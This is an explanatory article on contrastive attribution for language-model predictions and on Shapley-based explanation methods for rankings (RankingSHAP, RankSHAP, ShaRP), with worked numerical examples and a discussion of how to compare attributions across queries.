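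The table uses invented numbers for the "barking" sentence to show how erasure distinguishes the contrastive question from the isolated one. Its middle columns show how much each output word's logit falls when the analyst erases one input word.

| Word erased | Barking | Crying | Walking | Barking rather than crying | Barking rather than walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
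| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary attribution for "barking", "from" ranks first. It disappears when "barking" is contrasted with "walking" or "crying" because it supports all three verbs equally. "Dog" supports "barking" and "walking" but not "crying", and "stop" supports verbs for things people might want to stop.

### Tests on grammar

To test whether contrasting two words gives better evidence, Yin and Neubig needed sentences in which they knew which word should matter. They used BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences that differ in one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They ranked the input words by attribution and recorded the rank of the first word in that list that settles the grammar. The score is the average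 of one divided by this rank, so it is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Random values scored 0.58 and 0.59, so several of the ordinary attributions were no better than chance, and some of the contrastive ones were only slightly better.

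The results behind these averages differ widely between types of sentence. For GPT-2 and gradient times input, the contrast raised the score from 0.47 to 0.79 on pronouns that must match a person's gender, where the deciding word is about three tokens back. It lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.60 on one set of sentences in which a noun must agree with "this" or "these" immediately before it. Ordinary attributions favour the preceding word, so they do well when that is the deciding word.

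The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would choose as evidence. This is more plausible when the model gets the grammar right, and in those cases the contrast helped with every method. When GPT-2 assigned the ungrammatical word a higher probability, neither the contrastive nor the isolated version was clearly better. A low score in those cases may just mean that the model did not use the right evidence.

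Even when the foil is fixed, the choice of attribution method can affect the result. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example sentence in which the subject "report" requires "has" rather than "have". The three contrastive methods disagreed on this sentence, and none singled out "report". The paper's own method did, by adding up how much each input token changes the logit difference between "has" and "have" at each layer of the model. Circuit analysis, which looks for the internal components responsible for a behaviour, also commonly uses the logit difference.

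### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will write. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 answers. GPT-2's choice matched the original text in exactly half of the sentences, so a student who always picked the word that fitted best would not score well. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses and how often the students called an explanation useful.

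| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Contrastive explanations improved students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. The effect was the same size in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. For erasure, the share of explanations that students called useful rose much more, by 18 points. The task suited contrastive explanations because the students had to choose between exactly two words. Someone trying to predict a model's output without being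 given two candidates might benefit less.

### When the foil makes little difference

Later work found that contrastive and ordinary attributions are sometimes almost the same. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared the two for text classifiers. When the only labels were positive and negative, the correlation was above 0.99. They suggest that evidence for one of two classes already counts as evidence against the other.

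Eberle and colleagues then used five medical professions and eight classes of animal. The correlations between contrastive and isolated attributions were 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa models, 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2 models and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5 models. T5 generates its answer as text instead of selecting from a short list of classes, and they conclude that contrasts are likely to be most useful for models that generate text. The two kinds of attribution were also more alike when the model's prediction was more certain.

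The same researchers asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or why they were a nurse rather than a physician. People marked four words on average when the question included a foil, such as "physician", and eight when it didn't. But two people who had answered different questions agreed about as much as two who had answered the same question. The model's contrastive attributions were no closer to people's choices than its ordinary ones. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default, which goes against one of the main reasons for preferring contrastive explanations.

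In speech translation, the choice of formula can make a contrastive map closely resemble one made without a foil. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, studied how models that translate spoken English choose between masculine and feminine forms, such as "curioso" and "curiosa" for "curious" in Italian. They silenced parts of the recording and applied the erasure formula to probabilities. The resulting maps correlated at 0.86 to 0.94 with maps that used no foil.

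This is because the foil often has a tiny probability. Suppose the fact has a probability of 0.90 and the foil 0.01. Silencing one part of the recording halves both probabilities, and silencing another changes them to 0.80 and 0.10.

| Part silenced | Fall in the fact's probability | Difference formula | Share formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both probabilities halve | 0.45 | 0.445 | 0 |
| B: 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

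Part A matters for recognising the word but does not affect the balance between the two forms. The difference formula still ranks it first, because 0.005 of foil probability is very small compared with 0.45. Conti and colleagues instead measure the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities, $p_P/(p_P+p_Q)$, which Jacovi and colleagues had used for professions. With this measure, the correlation with the ordinary maps fell to between 0.29 and 0.43. For single-token words, the logit margin also avoids the problem, since halving both probabilities does not change it.

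A deletion test on 975 words in French translations supports the change. After the 2% of the recording that the difference formula ranked highest was deleted, the model produced either form of the word less than 20% of the time, which suggests that it needs those parts to produce the word at all. With the share formula, the model still produced one of the two forms in over 30% of cases after 20% of the recording was deleted. Deleting the top 5% turned more than 70% of the surviving feminine forms into masculine ones, but only about 30% of masculine forms ever became feminine. Conti and colleagues suspect that the model treats masculine as the default, so no particular sound triggers it.

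### Choosing the foil token

A useful foil differs from the fact in the property the analyst is asking about and in little else. If the fact is "herself", the foil "himself" isolates gender and "themselves" isolates number. A foil such as "the" would mostly show why the model wrote a pronoun.

Yin and Neubig looked for groups of foils that a model distinguishes from the fact using similar evidence. They took ten common words from each of eight parts of speech as facts and contrasted each with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences. Applying two attribution methods produced 800 million attributions. For each fact, they then clustered the foils with similar attributions.

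Many clusters matched grammatical categories. When the fact was "he", one cluster contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". The words closest to "she" in embedding space included "he" and "they", so the cluster does not just reflect similar embeddings. When the fact was "man", one cluster grouped "fruit", "ship" and "acid", which are all things that are not alive. "Black" had one cluster of colours and another that was mostly nationalities and regions, which correspond to two senses of the word. To cover the main reasons for a choice, an analyst could take one foil from each cluster instead of several from the same one. Not every cluster was as coherent, and one for "five" mixed "the", "to", "not" and "1".

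Foils longer than one token need extra care. In Italian, the token for "studente" (a male student) is also the beginning of "studentessa" (a female student), so its probability includes some of the feminine word's probability. Conti and colleagues correct for this by including the probability that the word ends there. In their tests, the correction made little difference to how well the attributions identified the evidence for gender.

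Analysts can also keep the token the same and contrast two prompts. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts a model's internal state for "The cold dog was" from its state for "The hot dog was" and looks up which words the difference favours. From the eighth layer on, these words include "fried" and "crispy". The paper warns that "every contrastive reading is pair-specific", and this is also true when the pair is two tokens.

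### Explaining why a model got something wrong

When a model makes a mistake, the correct token is an obvious foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures from four standard benchmarks. They attribute the margin between the wrong token that the model wrote and a token that would have put it back on course:

$$\Delta\ell=z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{right}}$$

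To divide this margin they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and works back through the model. At each layer, it splits the relevance of every internal value among the values in the layer below that produced it. Special rules handle the steps that are not linear. In practice, software can do this in a single backward pass. If $h_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the model's internal state for token $i$ at some layer, the token's relevance at that layer is approximately

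$$R_i=\sum_k h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial\,\Delta\ell}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

with derivatives modified to follow the rules. At the input layer, this is a refined version of contrastive gradient times input. A positive value means that the token supports the mistake, and a negative value means that it supports the correction. The variant that Tan and colleagues chose does not guarantee completeness, so the values need not sum to $\Delta\ell$.

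Applying the same calculation between pairs of layers produces an attribution graph, which traces how relevance moves from token to token through the model. The graph can reveal a conflict that the values for the input alone do not.

### Which failures the study could use

The method needs one wrong token and one right token, and most failures do not come with such a pair. Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two models chose tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89% of cases. Agreement fell to between 56% and 74% when the models had to choose exactly the same token. The stricter test matters because the attribution explains the choice at one exact position.

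To find the right token, they searched the ten most likely alternatives at that position, first in the failing model and then in a stronger one. If neither list contained a suitable token, they chose one by hand. They kept a pair only if substituting the right token led to a correct answer and the margin was above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

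| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input length in tokens | Usable | Lost for lack of a right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent in simulated apps | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 116 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The study therefore covers only mistakes that changing one token can repair. It excludes failures where the model lacks the knowledge or skill to finish the task even after a better start. Only 17% of the failures on GAIA2 are usable, so the method could explain at most that share of them.

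The number of cases is also unclear. The percentages imply about 145 usable failures on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, but an appendix gives the total as 57.

Tan and colleagues suggest that they could relax the selection. For 12 randomly chosen failures, they repeated the analysis with three other plausible correct tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most supported the mistake stayed the same. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on which of several good corrections is used, but it doesn't show what the method would find for failures that no single token can correct.

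### Missing commas and missing explanations

Two of the researchers examined the attributions and sorted the failures by whether the input values explained the mistake, only the graph did, or neither did. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input values explained most of the failures. Most commonly, a relevant part of the input had too little influence, but in other cases an irrelevant part had too much.

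One user asked for a trip itinerary in Shakespearean style and added, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With "and" as the right token, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative value. It did in Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same series, but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

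In another case, a user asked the model to repeat a request and then give its answer. After repeating the request, the model should have written a double angular bracket, but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions. The bracket and the word "brackets" in the prompt both had strongly negative values, yet the margin in favour of "First" was 5.25. According to the graph, the bracket was ahead by layer 16, but large contributions in layers 18, 20 and 23 then put "First" ahead.

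These categories depend on judgement. Before discussing their definitions, the two researchers agreed in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether an attribution explained a failure, and in 39% to 58% on the type of mistake. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% and 83% of the EvalPlus cases, respectively. "Too little influence" also partly restates the failure, because a model that prefers a comma must have given the instruction too little weight.

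In a separate test on 60 failures, Tan and colleagues counted how many of the highest-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 when they ranked tokens by plain gradients. This shows that the ranking finds tokens that matter to the mistake, but not that masking them produces the right answer. They didn't run the test with an ordinary attribution for the wrong token's logit, so the study can't show how much the foil contributed.

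The graph left many of the mathematics failures unexplained. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately 1.4, and its next digit was 0 instead of 1. No word in the problem favours one digit over the other, because the right digit depends on a calculation inside the model. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons, because their graphs combine all the numbers in a token's internal state into one value. They also note that a mistake can build up over several steps rather than occur at a single token.

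### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues then computed the same margins for Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most margins fell, and the larger model usually scored the right token above the wrong one. They divided each input into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request and the answer so far. The instruction's average value was zero or above in the smallest model and clearly negative in the larger two. All three parts had negative values in failures that the larger models corrected, while the values were nearly the same at every size in failures they did not correct.

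They found a similar trend during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected failures after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on example answers and followed the same token pairs through later checkpoints. The average margin fell steadily. The largest shifts in attribution came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mostly in the request and the answer so far. The instruction's attribution decreased more evenly. Training on preferred and rejected answers then made the attributions of all three parts more negative, and a final stage of reinforcement learning changed them only slightly.

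Tan and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that larger models and further training fix mistakes for the right reasons. Part of the result follows from the method, because the attributions roughly add up to the margin and so must become more negative overall when the margin falls below zero. The informative part is where the change occurs, and a shift in the values for the instruction suggests that the model uses the instruction better.

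The way the cases were selected also makes improvement more likely to appear. The smallest model or the earliest checkpoint got every case wrong by a clear margin, so almost any other version would do better on average. For the comparison of sizes, some of the right tokens came from a larger model's list of likely tokens, which makes that model more likely to prefer them. A fairer test would include cases that the small model got right and the large one got wrong.

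All the models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters. The failures come from Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters and from the early checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think. For every benchmark except GAIA2, the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Turning it back on left the analysis of 16 of 21 IFEval failures unchanged, but changed which tokens they had to compare in four others. Much larger models probably make fewer mistakes like the forbidden comma. If more of their remaining errors arise over long chains of reasoning, those errors would resemble the mathematics failures, for which the method worked worst.

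## Choosing what to explain in a ranking

A language model's choice between two tokens depends on one margin, but a ranking model outputs an order, and ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible orders. The Shapley formula subtracts one output from another, which is impossible with lists, so the analyst first has to choose a number to compute from the list.

Most ranking models score each candidate and sort by score, so one option is to attribute each score to the input features and average the results over the candidates. Researchers in information retrieval call this a pointwise explanation. It shows why the candidates score highly, but not why one is above another. For example, if an online shop ranks four pairs of headphones by adding up points for how well the description matches the search, for customer reviews and for being in stock, a pointwise explanation gives the average contribution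 of each feature to the four scores.

| Product | Match | Reviews | In stock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| X | 8 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

Against a reference with no points, the average pointwise attribution is 10 for being in stock, 5 for match and 2.75 for reviews. But removing the stock points from all four products would not change their order, because a feature that raises every score equally cancels when two products are compared. In the same way, adding the same function to every logit does not change the margin between two logits.

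People can make this mistake even when they know the scoring formula. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of eight college applicants ranked by a formula that gives school grades a weight of 0.4, a test score 0.4 and an essay 0.2. The essay has the lowest weight, but ranking the applicants by essay alone puts the same four at the top in the same order. Grades and test score add up to 9 for each of the top six applicants, so only the essay can separate them.

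### How RankingSHAP works

RankingSHAP, the method of Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, explains the list as a whole. To find $v(S)$, the value of keeping only the features in $S$, the software goes through four steps:

1. It draws a set of replacement values $b$ from the background data.
2. In every candidate, it replaces the features outside $S$ with the values in $b$, using the same values for all candidates.
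3. It runs the ranking model on the altered candidates to get a new order.
4. It applies the explanation objective $g$, which turns the new order into one number.

Averaging that number over many draws gives

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{b}\Bigl[g\bigl(R(\{(x_{j,S},\,b_{\bar S})\}_{j})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $R$ is the ranking model and $x_j$ is candidate $j$. Ordinary SHAP software can do the rest, because $g$ and $R$ together behave like a model with a single output. Heuss (2025), in *Responsible Advice-Giving Systems*, a doctoral thesis, calls the method a wrapper around SHAP and expects that many improvements to SHAP will carry over.

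In the headphone example, "in stock" now gets an attribution of zero because it never changes the order. A feature that all candidates share can still affect the order if it interacts with another feature. If the shop counted reviews only for products in stock, marking every product as out of stock would remove the effect of reviews and could reorder the list.

Masking the same feature in every candidate is simple in a table with one column per feature, but text has no such columns. In *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping*, Kim, Yoo and Kwak (2026) consider single words too small a unit for models that represent whole sentences and passages. They group related chunks of text from different documents and mask each group as one feature.

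### Explanation objectives

To explain the whole order, RankingSHAP uses Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orders agree. For $m$ candidates,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical lists have a tau of 1 and reversed lists a tau of −1. An analyst who cares only about the top $k$ can restrict the count to pairs that include a top-$k$ document.

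For one document $d$, the objective can be its negated rank, $g=-\operatorname{rank}(d)$, so that a higher number means a better place. Another option is exposure, an estimate of how much attention a position attracts. Heuss prints it as $1/\log_2(\operatorname{rank})$, which is undefined for first place, but presumably meant the usual formula, $1/\log_2(\operatorname{rank}+1)$. Moving from second place to first then adds 0.37, while moving from tenth to ninth adds only 0.01. Heuss also suggests comparing the positions of two groups of documents, but leaves applying this to fairness for future work.

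The headphones show how much depends on the objective. "In stock" can be left out, since it has no effect.

| Features kept | New order | Kendall's tau | Original top two still in the top two | Position of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tied | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Match | X, W, Y, Z | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviews | W, Z, Y, X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | W, X, Y, Z | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first row gives the averages over all possible ways of breaking the tie. The Shapley values follow from these numbers.

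| Objective | Match | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order (Kendall's tau) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Products kept in the top two | 1 | 0 |
| Places gained by W | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Match accounts for five times as much of the whole order as reviews do, but the ratio is reversed for W's first place. Reviews contribute nothing to membership of the top two. Someone who saw only the 0.17 attributed to reviews for the whole order might tell the maker of W that its reviews hardly mattered.

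The rule for breaking ties can matter as much as the objective. When every feature is masked, all candidates are identical, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the starting value $v(\emptyset)$. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) breaks ties by the order of the rows in the table. If the shop did the same and its catalogue listed the products as W, X, Y, Z, the tau for no features would be 1 instead of 0, and the Shapley values for the whole order would be 0.33 for match and −0.33 for reviews.

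Standke and colleagues sort objectives into those about the whole order, the top $k$ and a single record, and ask which can be computed exactly in a reasonable time when there are many features. When the score is a sum of moderately sized whole numbers, Kendall's tau and a record's position can be, because both are built up from pairs of records and require only the probability that one record comes before another. Whether a record reaches the top $k$ depends on many such comparisons at once, and computing this exactly is intractable in general. Sampling gives good approximations in all these cases.

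### Testing RankingSHAP

The 2024 version of the RankingSHAP paper includes a benchmark on two public collections of search data. MQ2008 has 800 queries and 46 features, and MSLR-10k has 10,000 queries and 136 features. The researchers trained a ranking model on each and used Shapley values for Kendall's tau, estimated from 65,536 samples, as the ground truth. They then ran each method with far less computation and measured how many places, on average, a feature's importance rank was off.

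| Method | MQ2008, top 3 features | MQ2008, all | MSLR-10k, top 3 features | MSLR-10k, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 21.1 | 15.3 | 66.9 | 45.3 |
| Pointwise SHAP | 2.7 | 8.4 | 24.1 | 33.3 |
| RankLIME | 1.2 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 36.8 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 26.4 |

RankingSHAP finds the three most important features almost perfectly, but its order for all 136 features of MSLR-10k is much less accurate.

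The ground truth is what RankingSHAP is designed to estimate. Its error of 0.1 therefore shows that a small sample gives nearly the same top features as a large one, but not that Kendall's tau is the right quantity to explain. Pointwise SHAP explains the scores of the top five documents, so its error of 24.1 comes partly from explaining a different quantity. RankLIME, a version of LIME for rankings, is a fairer comparison because the researchers gave it the same objective as RankingSHAP. They also advised caution about the results because exact ground-truth values may be impossible to obtain.

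These figures should be cited as results of the 2024 version. The abstract of the version Heuss and colleagues published at SIGIR 2025 instead describes tests of correctness and completeness, where completeness means how much of the relevant information an explanation captures, not that the values add up. The chapter of Heuss's thesis with the same title as the SIGIR paper does not contain the benchmark, and states that "there is nothing like a ground truth explanation".

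The thesis tests the methods by masking features. The preservation check masks all features except those an explanation ranks highest, and if the explanation is good, the order should stay nearly intact. The deletion check masks only those top features, and the order should change a lot. When RankingSHAP's top ten features were kept, the new order had a tau of about 0.7 with the original on MQ2008 and 0.6 on MSLR-10k. When those ten were masked, tau fell below 0.2 on MQ2008 and below 0.4 on MSLR-10k.

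RankingSHAP outperformed every other method on deletion and all but one on preservation. The exception was a greedy method that picks features one at a time to maximise the quantity the check measures. RankingSHAP's tau objective also resembles the measure used in these checks, so Heuss added a check based on exposure. On that measure, masking RankingSHAP's top features changed the list three to five times as much as masking random ones. An objective that gave more weight to the top of the list did better on exposure than plain tau, as expected. These checks use only the set of top features, so they provide little evidence about whether the attribution values are accurate.

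Pointwise methods also have trouble with the task they were made for. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* tested several of them on LambdaMART, a common type of ranking model, using MQ2008, MSLR-10k and a Yahoo dataset. None was consistently faithful to the model across all datasets and measures.

### RankSHAP and the quality of a ranking

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025), in *RankSHAP*, also apply the Shapley formula to a number computed from the list, but their number measures how good the list is for the person searching. They start with two requirements for such a measure. If a document becomes more relevant, the measure should not fall (relevance sensitivity). If two documents swap places so that the more relevant one moves up, it should not fall either (position sensitivity). They conclude that a measure satisfies both if and only if it has the form

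$$V=\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(\text{rel}_j)\,h(j)$$

where $\text{rel}_j$ is the relevance of the document in position $j$. Here $g$ is a gain that never falls as relevance rises, and $h$ is a discount that never rises further down the list.

Their experiments use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the standard measure of search quality. In its simplest version, an item's gain is its relevance, and the discount at position $j$ is $1/\log_2(j+1)$. NDCG sums each item's gain times its discount and divides the result by the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

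Because of that division, NDCG violates relevance sensitivity. Take two documents with relevances of 1 and 0, in that order, which gives an NDCG of 1. If the second document's relevance rises to 2, the list is no longer in the best order and NDCG drops to 0.86. The violation is harmless within a single explanation, because the relevances stay fixed and the division only rescales the values.

Relevance ideally comes from human judgements. Suppose X is the only pair of headphones the shopper wants. The shop's order puts X second and has an NDCG of 0.63. Match alone would put X first and score 1, reviews alone would put it last and score 0.43, and a random order would average 0.64. The Shapley values are 0.28 for match and −0.29 for reviews. Reviews had a positive value for Kendall's tau because they helped produce the shop's order, but they made that order worse for this shopper.

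When human judgements are missing, Chowdhury and colleagues infer relevance from other signals, such as clicks or the ranking model's own scores. If the model's scores are used as relevance, the model's order is perfect by definition, and NDCG measures how much of that order remains when features are masked. The values for the headphones are then 0.022 for match and 0.020 for reviews. Without the ten points that every product gets for being in stock, they would be 0.047 and 0.044. "In stock" still gets zero, but it roughly halves the other two values, because adding the same amount to every product's relevance brings the NDCG values of different orders closer together.

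Chowdhury and colleagues tested RankSHAP on two text collections, MS MARCO and Robust04, with words as features and ranking models that ranged from a classic keyword formula to the language model Llama 2. RankSHAP beat the best earlier method by about 26% on fidelity, which measures how well an attribution accounts for the model's ranking, and by about 20% on a weighted version of that measure.

They also report a user study in which the attributions agreed with human intuition. Such agreement helps searchers understand an explanation, but a model may rank documents for reasons that nobody would find intuitive, and a faithful attribution would have to show those reasons.

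### The dispute over axioms

Chowdhury and colleagues restate the Shapley conditions for rankings, with $V$ as the measure of quality. Completeness becomes rank-efficiency, the dummy condition (a feature that never changes $V$ gets zero) becomes rank-missingness, and symmetry becomes rank-symmetry. They replace additivity with rank-monotonicity. Under this condition, if a feature adds at least as much to $V$ in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its value in the first model must be at least as high.

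The RankSHAP paper reports that RankSHAP satisfies all four axioms and that RankingSHAP satisfies none. But the RankingSHAP paper claims that its method inherits SHAP's axioms, because it applies SHAP to the ranking model and objective combined into one function.

The charge rests on how Chowdhury and colleagues write down the rival method. KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a simple additive model to the outputs for many combinations of features. For RankingSHAP, they give the quantity to be minimised as

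$$\sum_{z}\bigl[\tau\bigl(f_R(z),\,g(z)\bigr)\bigr]^2\,\pi(z)$$

Here $z$ is a combination of features, $f_R$ the ranking model, $g$ the fitted model and $\pi$ a weight. In this version, tau compares the two models' lists. Minimising it would favour a fitted model whose lists have no correlation with the ranking model's, which would make a strange explanation.

The algorithm that Heuss and colleagues describe works differently. It uses tau to compare the masked list with the original list, which gives one number $v(z)$ for each combination, and KernelSHAP then minimises

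$$\sum_{z}\bigl[v(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2\,\pi(z)$$

where $g(z)$ is also a single number. This is the ordinary SHAP calculation, and its exact solution satisfies the Shapley conditions for $v$. On this point the RankingSHAP authors are right.

The charge holds in a weaker form, because RankingSHAP does break the four conditions if $V$ has to be NDCG. Its values for the headphones sum to 1, while the difference in NDCG for the shopper who wants X is −0.01. RankingSHAP would also give a non-zero value to a feature that only decides whether Y or Z comes third, although that feature never affects this shopper's NDCG. But RankSHAP breaks the same conditions if $V$ is Kendall's tau, which cannot be written as a sum of gains times discounts.

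The conditions therefore do not determine which number to explain. Chowdhury and colleagues apply Shapley's theorem to $V$ to prove that only RankSHAP satisfies the conditions. That step does not require $V$ to measure quality, so the same proof works for tau. An engineer who wants to know which features help searchers has good reason to choose NDCG with human judgements, while an auditor who wants to know what produced the order, good or bad, would do better with tau.

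### Explaining one candidate's place

A rejected job applicant may want an explanation of their own result rather than of the whole list. Pliatsika and colleagues built ShaRP for such cases. It changes one candidate's features, leaves the other candidates as they are, and attributes the candidate's score, rank, or presence in the top $k$ to those features. They object that RankingSHAP and RankSHAP cannot explain individual outcomes because they alter all candidates at once. This objection is too strong for RankingSHAP, which has an objective for explaining a single document's position, but altering one candidate does explain something different from altering all of them.

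The table compares the two approaches for W's first place, with ties again averaged. ShaRP normally takes replacement values from the ranked candidates, here X, Y and Z. The bottom row instead uses a single reference from outside the list, an out-of-stock product with 5 points for match and 2 for reviews.

| What is masked | Match | Reviews | In stock | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four products (RankingSHAP) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
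| Only W, with values from X, Y and Z (ShaRP) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only W, with values from the out-of-stock product | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the bottom row, being in stock matters most. Without those ten points, W would come last whatever its other features, because its rivals would still have their ten. A feature that all candidates share doesn't explain their order, but removing it from one candidate can still send that candidate to the bottom.

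The choice between score and rank also matters in real data. Pliatsika and colleagues examined a ranking of 189 US computer science departments, based on how much their staff publish in four areas. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to Texas A&M's score, and theory lowered it. Computer systems research contributed most to the university's rank, and theory improved it slightly. Further down the list, many departments have nearly the same score, so the contributions to the score become small and hard to tell apart. The contributions to rank remain large there, because a few extra papers can move a department many places.

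Near the top of a ranking, a higher score may not improve an applicant's rank. If Dia, who is third among the eight college applicants, had a perfect essay, her score would rise from 4.4 to 4.6, but she would only tie with the two applicants ahead of her and stay third on the list. The better essay would get credit in an attribution of her score but not in an attribution of her rank.

ShaRP can also explain why one candidate ranks above another, by using the lower-ranked candidate as the reference for the higher-ranked one. When the score is the quantity being explained, W's two-point lead over X is the sum of −2 for match, +4 for reviews and 0 for being in stock. W's five-point lead over Y is the sum of +2 for match and +3 for reviews, so match reduces W's lead over X but adds to its lead over Y.

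## Comparing attributions across queries

An analyst may compare two searches or two loan applicants to find out where a model treats a feature differently. Each search or applicant is a separate query with its own attribution. Comparing two attributions is informative only if their values measure the same thing.

### What must stay the same

Attributions can be compared across queries only if they use the same reference, explanation objective and model version. For the applicant with both a steady income and collateral, income received 20 points when the reference had neither feature and 30 when the reference had only collateral. A lender who used one reference for the first of two identical applicants and the other for the second would see a 10-point gap caused entirely by the references. In the headphone ranking, reviews had a value of 0.17 for the whole order and 1.25 for W's first place,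 so an analyst who changed the objective between searches could mistake the difference for a change in the model's behaviour. The model version must match because retraining can alter how the model uses a feature.

The output scale determines what counts as zero. In the ranking of 189 computer science departments that Pliatsika and colleagues studied, over 70% of the departments score below the mean, because a few score very highly. A department two-fifths of the way down the list is therefore below average in score but above average in rank, so its contributions add up to a loss when the output is score and a gain when it is rank. Pliatsika and colleagues also state that in their method for comparing two items, the contributions add up to half the difference in rank. Shapley values against a single reference normally add up to the whole difference, so the two kinds of value do not belong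 in the same chart.

Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, depends on the length of the list. Swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.33 in a list of three, to 0.67 in a list of four and to 0.96 in a list of ten. A feature that decides the order of one pair of candidates will therefore look more important in a short list than in a long one.

The difference between two attributions has to be larger than its sampling error. An analyst can reduce this error by using the same references for both queries and subtracting the attributions reference by reference, then compute the confidence interval from those differences.

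Half of the lender's past applicants had neither feature, 30% had only income and 20% had only collateral. Measured against this group, income is worth an average of 16 points to an applicant with both features and 9 points to one with income alone. If the lender draws 100 references separately for each applicant, the interval for the difference is about 7 ± 2.6. If it uses the same 100 references for both, the difference for each reference is either 0 or 10, and the interval narrows to about 7 ± 0.9.

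Heuss and colleagues ran RankingSHAP repeatedly on the MQ2008 search data and found that its values depend on the references chosen as background data. When every run used the same background data, the standard deviation of the values fell below 0.003 as they drew more samples. The values varied more when the background data changed between runs, and beyond a certain point drawing more samples no longer reduced that variation.

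### Subtracting two attributions or comparing directly

Even when all these conditions hold, subtracting one attribution from another can differ from attributing the difference directly. An example in the loan model, $f(a,b)=10a+20ab$, is the comparison between applicant (1,1), who has income and collateral, and applicant (1,0), who has only income.

| Calculation | Income | Collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
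| (1,1) against (0,0) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| (1,0) against (0,0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First row minus second row | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (1,1) against (1,0) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Both methods divide the same 20-point difference between the two applicants. Subtracting one applicant's attributions from the other's assigns 10 points to income, even though both applicants have the same income. The direct comparison uses one applicant as the reference for the other, so a feature with the same value for both gets zero, and collateral gets all 20 points.

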